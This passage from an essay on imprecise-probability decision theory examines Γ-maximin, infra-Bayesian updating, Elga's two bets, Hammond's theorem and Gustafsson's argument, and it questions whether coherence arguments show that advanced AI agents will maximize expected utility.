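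An infra-Bayesian agent combines worst-case reasoning with an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. It finds an option's lowest expected utility under each hypothesis, then averages these values, weighted by the prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about Seidenfeld's event, one that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and one that p is exactly 0.7. Option A is worth 0.25 under the first and 0.7 under the second, so it scores 0.475 and beats the sure 0.4 of option C. An agent that took the worst case over both hypotheses together would value A at 0.25 and choose C.

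A single credal set in which p runs from 0.475 to 0.725 gives the same ranking, so at the first choice the agent is still following Γ-maximin, with a set that the prior has narrowed. A hypothesis under which every action leads to the same result, however bad, adds the same amount to every option's score and does not affect the choice.

### An update that remembers the other branches

Infra-Bayesianism differs from standard Γ-maximin in how it updates on evidence. It represents beliefs by a set of a-measures, which are pairs (m, b). Here m is a measure like a probability function, except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number representing value from branches that did not occur. The agent rates an action by the minimum, over all the pairs, of b plus the expected utility under m. At the start, each m is an ordinary probability function and each b is 0.

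When the agent observes an event L, every pair changes as follows:

(m, b) becomes (m restricted to L, b + the value m assigns outside L).

The value outside L is the utility the agent would have obtained in the other branches, weighted by their probabilities under m. The agent does not scale each m back up to 1 separately, so a function that gave L a low probability keeps a small measure. The agent then renormalizes the whole set by subtracting one constant from every score and multiplying by one positive factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

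Kosoy and Appel use an example to explain why b is needed. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

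Always saying "tails" has an expected utility of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees at least 0.5. Naming the side that came up has an expected utility of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the best plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads, however, the agent is indifferent after prior-by-prior updating, because either word yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. It then has no reason to keep to its plan.

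The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Heads has a measure of 0.5 in both environments. "Tails" now scores 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while "heads" scores 1 and 0.25. The minimums are 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", the same as those of the complete plans, so the agent says "tails".

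The update has the same effect in Seidenfeld's problem. Suppose the agent has looked, the coin has landed heads, and it would have bought D after tails. The tails branch contributes 0.5 × (1 − p − 0.35), or 0.325 − 0.5p. Buying D now contributes 0.5 × (p − 0.35), or 0.5p − 0.175. The total is 0.15 whatever p is. If the agent takes the 0.05 instead, the total is 0.35 − 0.5p, which falls to −0.025 when p is 0.75. So the agent buys. (The theory puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, which would not affect the comparison.)

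| What the agent would have done after tails | Score for buying D after heads | Score for taking 0.05 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Buy D | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| Take 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.05 |

Updating with the number b preserves the hedge between A and B that prior-by-prior updating loses when the coin lands. An agent that updates this way has no new preferences to resist, unlike a resolute agent. It can expect 0.15 under every probability in Γ, compared with 0.05 for the agent that enlarged its set. It also has no reason to avoid the coin, since it can carry out any plan it makes for using the result.

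But with this update, the agent keeps whatever plan it already has, even if another is better. If it expected to take the 0.05 after tails, it will take the 0.05 after heads too, because buying after heads alone would give it only half a hedge. It then has no reason to change its plan after either result, although buying after both would be worth 0.10 more. To find the best plan, the agent therefore has to compare complete plans at the start rather than settle each branch separately.

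The new beliefs also depend on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done after a different observation, both of which Bayes' rule ignores. Two agents with the same credal set can therefore see the same coin land heads and end up with different a-measures. An agent with a single probability function does not need this information, because its b adds the same amount to every action's score. With a set, b can differ between members and change which one is the worst case, so the agent has to consult its utility function when it updates its beliefs, not only when it chooses an action.

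### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a proof-of-concept agent that uses this update. It handles repeated choices that have finitely many outcomes and don't affect the situation the agent faces next. The agent stores a finite set of a-measures, rates a list of candidate policies by their lowest value over the set, acts on the best one and then updates. It needs to store only the corners of the set, because the update never creates new ones. Given a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

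The most informative test has two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. The agent does not know which arm is which. The better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 in a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but no probabilities for whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both questions. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

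| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior. An agent would lose that much by playing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world. The comparison leaves out Bayesian agents with intermediate priors, such as one that gives risky and safe worlds equal probability.

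In a simpler test, each arm's probability of giving a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would have kept doing so no matter how often the first arm had given more. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is correct when an adversary may control the rewards. They add that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm.

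These results are more relevant to worst-case choice than to dynamic consistency. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents but not with a Γ-maximin agent that updates prior by prior, so the figures do not show how much the number b contributed. They did not study problems with several dependent steps, such as looking at a coin and then deciding whether to buy, and left these to future work.

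## Can an agent that follows the rule be exploited?

Critics of Γ-maximin use the word "exploitable" for several failings. The agent might accept a Dutch book and so lose for certain. It might carry out a dominated plan, which does worse than another available plan in every state of the world but may not leave the agent poorer than it began. Or it might pay for something useless, such as not seeing a coin. How serious these failings are depends mostly on whether the agent learns anything between its choices and whether it plans ahead.

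### Bets accepted together

Seidenfeld has a short proof that the rule never leads to a Dutch book, a package of bets that loses in every state, when beliefs stay fixed. Suppose Γ-maximin strictly prefers each of several bets to the status quo, worth 0. Each bet's lower expectation is then above 0, so each has a positive expected utility under every probability function in Γ. The package's expected utility under any of these functions is the sum of the bets' expected utilities, so it is also positive. A Dutch book would have a negative expected utility under every function, so these bets cannot form one.

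The proof covers only bets that the agent compares with a constant, using one credal set. Outside those limits, a myopic agent, which judges each choice separately, can lose. Suppose it must choose between A and a sure 0.4, and then between B and another sure 0.4. It takes the sure amount twice and gets 0.8, although A and B together pay 1 whether or not E occurs. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) describes a similar pair of choices in which an agent following the older maximin rule can be exploited.

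A myopic agent can be exploited when it receives new information. Before the coin toss, it values D at 0.50, so it will buy D for 0.40. After the toss it values D at only 0.25 and will sell it for 0.30. It loses 0.10 however the coin lands, although it approved of each trade at the time.

A foresighted agent will not buy D if it knows that this offer is coming. But if it already owns D and learns that someone will offer it 0.30 after the toss, it predicts that it will sell, so it values its position at only 0.30. It would therefore pay 0.10 to stop the offer, because D less 0.10 is worth 0.40. Whoever threatened to make the offer collects 0.10 without risk, even though the agent could have kept D without paying by refusing the offer.

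### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga proposes a test in which an agent gets two offers in quick succession and learns nothing between them. Bet 1 loses $10 if a proposition H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Together the bets pay $5 for certain, so Elga holds that any rational agent will accept at least one. An agent with an exact probability for H always accepts at least one, since Bet 1 is favorable when that probability is below 0.6 and Bet 2 is favorable when it is above 0.4.

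Suppose instead that the probability of H ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Each bet on its own has a lower expectation of −$3.75, so a myopic agent refuses both. A foresighted agent considers what it will do about Bet 2 after each possible first choice:

| First choice | Lower expectation if it then accepts Bet 2 | Lower expectation if it then refuses Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet 1 | $5 | −$3.75 |
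| Refuse Bet 1 | −$3.75 | $0 |

The agent will accept Bet 2 if it accepts Bet 1, and refuse Bet 2 otherwise. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

Elga originally listed Γ-maximin among the rules that permit an agent to refuse both bets. After a long correspondence with Seidenfeld, he withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He accepted that the rule "escapes the criticisms" but pointed out that it can still require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

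Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the agent takes at least one bet whatever its interval for H. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, the agent will accept Bet 2 even if it refused Bet 1. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, the lower expectation of refusing Bet 1 is at most $0 and that of accepting it is at least $5, so the agent accepts Bet 1. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and is certain that they will not change, that it will remember its first choice, and that it will choose rationally at the second.

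Γ-maximin does better here than E-admissibility, which fails the test even on these assumptions because it does not settle whether the agent will accept Bet 2. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet 2, whatever it does about Bet 1. E-admissibility then allows it to refuse Bet 1, because refusing is better if the probability of H is 0.75, and afterward to refuse Bet 2, because refusing is better if the probability is 0.25.

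Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to any defense that relies on the agent predicting its own choices. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise beliefs typically bet on a whim, and could easily have chosen differently with the same evidence and preferences. They cannot predict what they will do about Bet 2, so they cannot reason backward from that choice. Mahtani asks for a rule that allows for this instability and still makes it irrational to refuse both bets.

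This is a good objection to Γ-maximin as a description of hesitant people. It is less effective against an agent that reliably compares lower expectations, since such an agent can work out its later choice. The agent doesn't need to be certain of that choice. If it thinks it has an even chance of accepting Bet 2, regardless of what it does first and whether H is true, the lower expectation is about $0.63 for accepting Bet 1 and about −$1.88 for refusing it. Both fall to −$3.75, so that the rule permits either, only if the agent has no idea how it will choose.

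In Elga's case, an agent that has accepted Bet 1 still holds it when Bet 2 is offered, and can see that the two together are safe. In Seidenfeld's problem, the hedge is between heads and tails, so the agent loses it when it updates each prior on how the coin landed.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed how general this conflict is. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, considers how an agent behaves in decision trees, whose branches may be its own choices, chance events with known probabilities or uncertain states of the world. The argument uses four conditions:

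- The agent has some way of behaving in every finite tree.
- At each point in a tree, it behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- The outcomes it may end up choosing depend only on which outcomes are available, and not on the shape of the tree.
- Its behavior is continuous, so that tiny changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference.

The first three conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. Adding Continuity gives expected utility for known probabilities, and further assumptions extend the result to uncertain events such as E. In a later version, Hammond proves that an agent can plan in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy Ordering, Independence and a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle.

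Suppose a decision tree starts with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets B. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between A and C, the sure 0.4. Treated as a new problem, this choice goes to C under Γ-maximin. But among complete plans, Γ-maximin picks the one that takes A after heads, which is worth 0.5, over the one that takes C, which is worth 0.325. An agent following the rule therefore cannot both treat the later choice as a new problem and ignore the shape of the tree. An agent that does both in every tree must satisfy Independence.

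Each way of living with Γ-maximin gives up one of Hammond's conditions, with different results in Seidenfeld's problem:

| Agent | What it gives up | What it does | Expected utility under every probability in Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresighted | Ignoring the shape of the tree | Buys D blind for 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Resolute | Treating later choices as new problems | Looks, then buys D for 0.35 | 0.15 |
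| Infra-Bayesian | Treating later choices as new problems | Looks, then buys D for 0.35 | 0.15 |
| With the rectangular hull | Using the same beliefs in every tree | Looks, then takes 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under E-admissibility, the shape of the decision tree can also affect what the agent ends up choosing. The rule excludes C when the agent chooses among A, B and C at once, but the agent may end up with C if it can first turn down A and then choose between B and C.

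McClennen defended the resolute agent at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). This agent does best in Seidenfeld's problem, but only by acting against its current ranking. After heads, it buys even though it values buying at −0.10 and could take 0.05 instead. Mahtani reports that Elga rejects this kind of solution on the grounds that "stick to your plans" cannot be a basic rule of rationality. McClennen's side can point out that, before the toss, the plan was better under every probability in Γ. But if p is 0.25 and the coin has landed heads, buying now lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.15.

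The infra-Bayesian agent makes the same purchase without that conflict, because it still counts the tails branch when ranking its options. It reasons differently from the resolute agent but behaves the same way in this problem. Both would buy A for 0.35 as the second half of their plan but turn down the same purchase as a new problem. Someone who thinks that only future consequences should matter will object to both.

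### Gustafsson's argument against Ellsberg's preferences

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson turns Raiffa's comparison of two coin-toss plans for Ellsberg's urn into an argument about sequential choice. A fair coin decides which of two choices the agent will face. After heads, it can bet on red for a fee or on black for free. After tails, it can bet on "not red" for a fee or on "not black" for free. It owes the fee whether it wins or loses.

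If utility is linear in money, a Γ-maximin agent values the bet with the fee $33.33 more than the free bet in each pair, before subtracting the fee. It will therefore choose the bet with the fee after either result, even if the fee is $33. Choosing the free bet both times would have given it the same even chance of $100, as Raiffa's comparison showed, and it would have paid nothing.

Gustafsson concludes that Ellsberg's preferences are irrational, on these assumptions:

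- A strict preference survives a small enough worsening of the preferred option.
- A rational agent does not follow a plan if it prefers another plan that it could intentionally follow from the same point.
- One prospect is better than another if each of its outcomes is better than an equally likely outcome of the other.
- Rational preferences never force an agent, in any possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality.

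Γ-maximin respects the conditions about small losses and equally likely outcomes. A resolute agent rejects the requirement to follow its current preferences at every point, because it would stick to the free bets after the coin landed. Foresight alone does not help, because the agent has nothing to decide before the toss. Gustafsson adds that an earlier choice between facing the problem and taking the inferior prospect would not help either.

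Hill's reply, the most serious to arguments of this type, is that dynamic consistency is about an agent's plans, so it should apply to the possibilities the agent itself expects, not to a theorist's decision tree. A common argument against Ellsberg's preferences assumes, in effect, that the agent expects to learn only whether the ball is yellow. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent with this expectation would have rectangular beliefs, and so would not have Ellsberg's preferences. A dynamically consistent agent that does have them must therefore expect to learn something else, so the argument does not apply to it.

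Gustafsson's tree is harder to escape in this way because the agent learns how a coin landed and nothing about the urn. Beliefs that are rectangular for the coin can preserve Ellsberg's preferences after either result. An agent with such beliefs values the plan with the fees at $50 minus the fee and the free plan at $16.67, so it is consistent when it pays. But its low value for the free plan comes from a probability function that makes black impossible after heads and yellow impossible after tails. As in Seidenfeld's problem, enlarging the set wrongly makes the coin count as evidence.

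### The dispute about AI agents

Some writers on AI safety use similar arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They argue that an agent that does not do so is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid such strategies. The "coherence theorems" often cited for the first premise do not establish it. Savage's theorem and the earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern show which axioms make an agent equivalent to an expected utility maximizer, but neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

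Money-pump arguments describe trades that leave an agent worse off if it violates some axiom. Gustafsson (2022) gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and Independence, and something close to one for continuity. But they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and the arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

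Defenders of the prediction can answer that they do not need a theorem, because a money pump with plausible assumptions gives a designer, or the system itself, enough reason to remove the weakness. They can also answer that the protective policy makes choices depend on the past, and that an agent using it may come to behave as if it had filled in its missing preferences.

Γ-maximin is a better example for the defenders than incomplete preferences are. Its ranking is complete and transitive, so the protective policy doesn't help an agent that follows it. An agent that applies the rule again at each step will buy D blind for 0.40, and so carry out a dominated plan, even if it knows every offer in advance and reasons correctly about its own behavior.

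Violating Independence exposes an agent to dominated plans only if the agent also treats each later choice as a new problem. An agent can instead rank complete plans by their lower expectations at the start and then carry out the best one. It then never follows a plan that another available plan beats in every state, because the better plan would have had a higher lower expectation. This agent still violates Independence, since it has Ellsberg's preferences when it faces either pair of bets alone.

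Even so, such an agent may be hard to distinguish from one that maximizes expected utility. If it can randomize among its plans, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem the plan it chooses also maximizes expected utility under some probability in Γ. In Seidenfeld's problem that probability is p = 0.5. An observer can then identify the agent only by comparing its choices across separate problems and finding that no single probability fits them all. If the agent cannot randomize, one problem may be enough to identify it. Offered only A, B and C, it picks C, which is not best under any probability, although neither A nor B beats C in every state.

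### Whether the rule recommends itself

Pettigrew doubts that exploitation arguments can show whether a decision rule is correct, because they judge it by a few special sequences of choices. A rule that does badly in those might do well enough in other problems to compensate. Weighing the good results against the bad requires a decision rule, and Pettigrew proposes using the one under examination. A rule undermines itself if it forbids its own use. Pettigrew argues that no such rule can be correct, since it can't be irrational to use a rule that is right about what is rational. The test also involves only one choice, so a defender cannot reply that an agent's earlier and later selves are different decision makers.

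*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) shows that Γ-maximin fails this test under some kinds of uncertainty about which problem the agent will face. The small tree used for Hammond's theorem gives an example. Suppose the agent has an even chance of facing the choice between A and C, and will otherwise receive B. It must leave instructions for someone who will choose on its behalf. The possible instructions have the same lower expectations as the complete plans in that tree, so an agent following Γ-maximin would tell that person to take A. If the agent faced the choice itself, it would take C.

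In this example, the rule recommends against its own choice of C whenever the probability of facing A and C is above 0 and below about 0.77. Above that, B is too unlikely to provide much of a hedge, so the rule recommends taking C. Nothing in the rule guarantees that the probability will fall in this favorable range, though a defender could say that an agent should expect it to.

Savage's version of expected utility theory always passes this test. E-admissibility always permits at least one way of choosing that is compatible with it, but it forbids many others. Pettigrew and colleagues show that E-admissibility requires the agent to choose, almost surely, as if it used one probability function across all the problems it might face. An agent that meets this requirement may keep its credal set as a description of the evidence, but it will choose as if it had picked a single member of the set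 and maximized expected utility with it.
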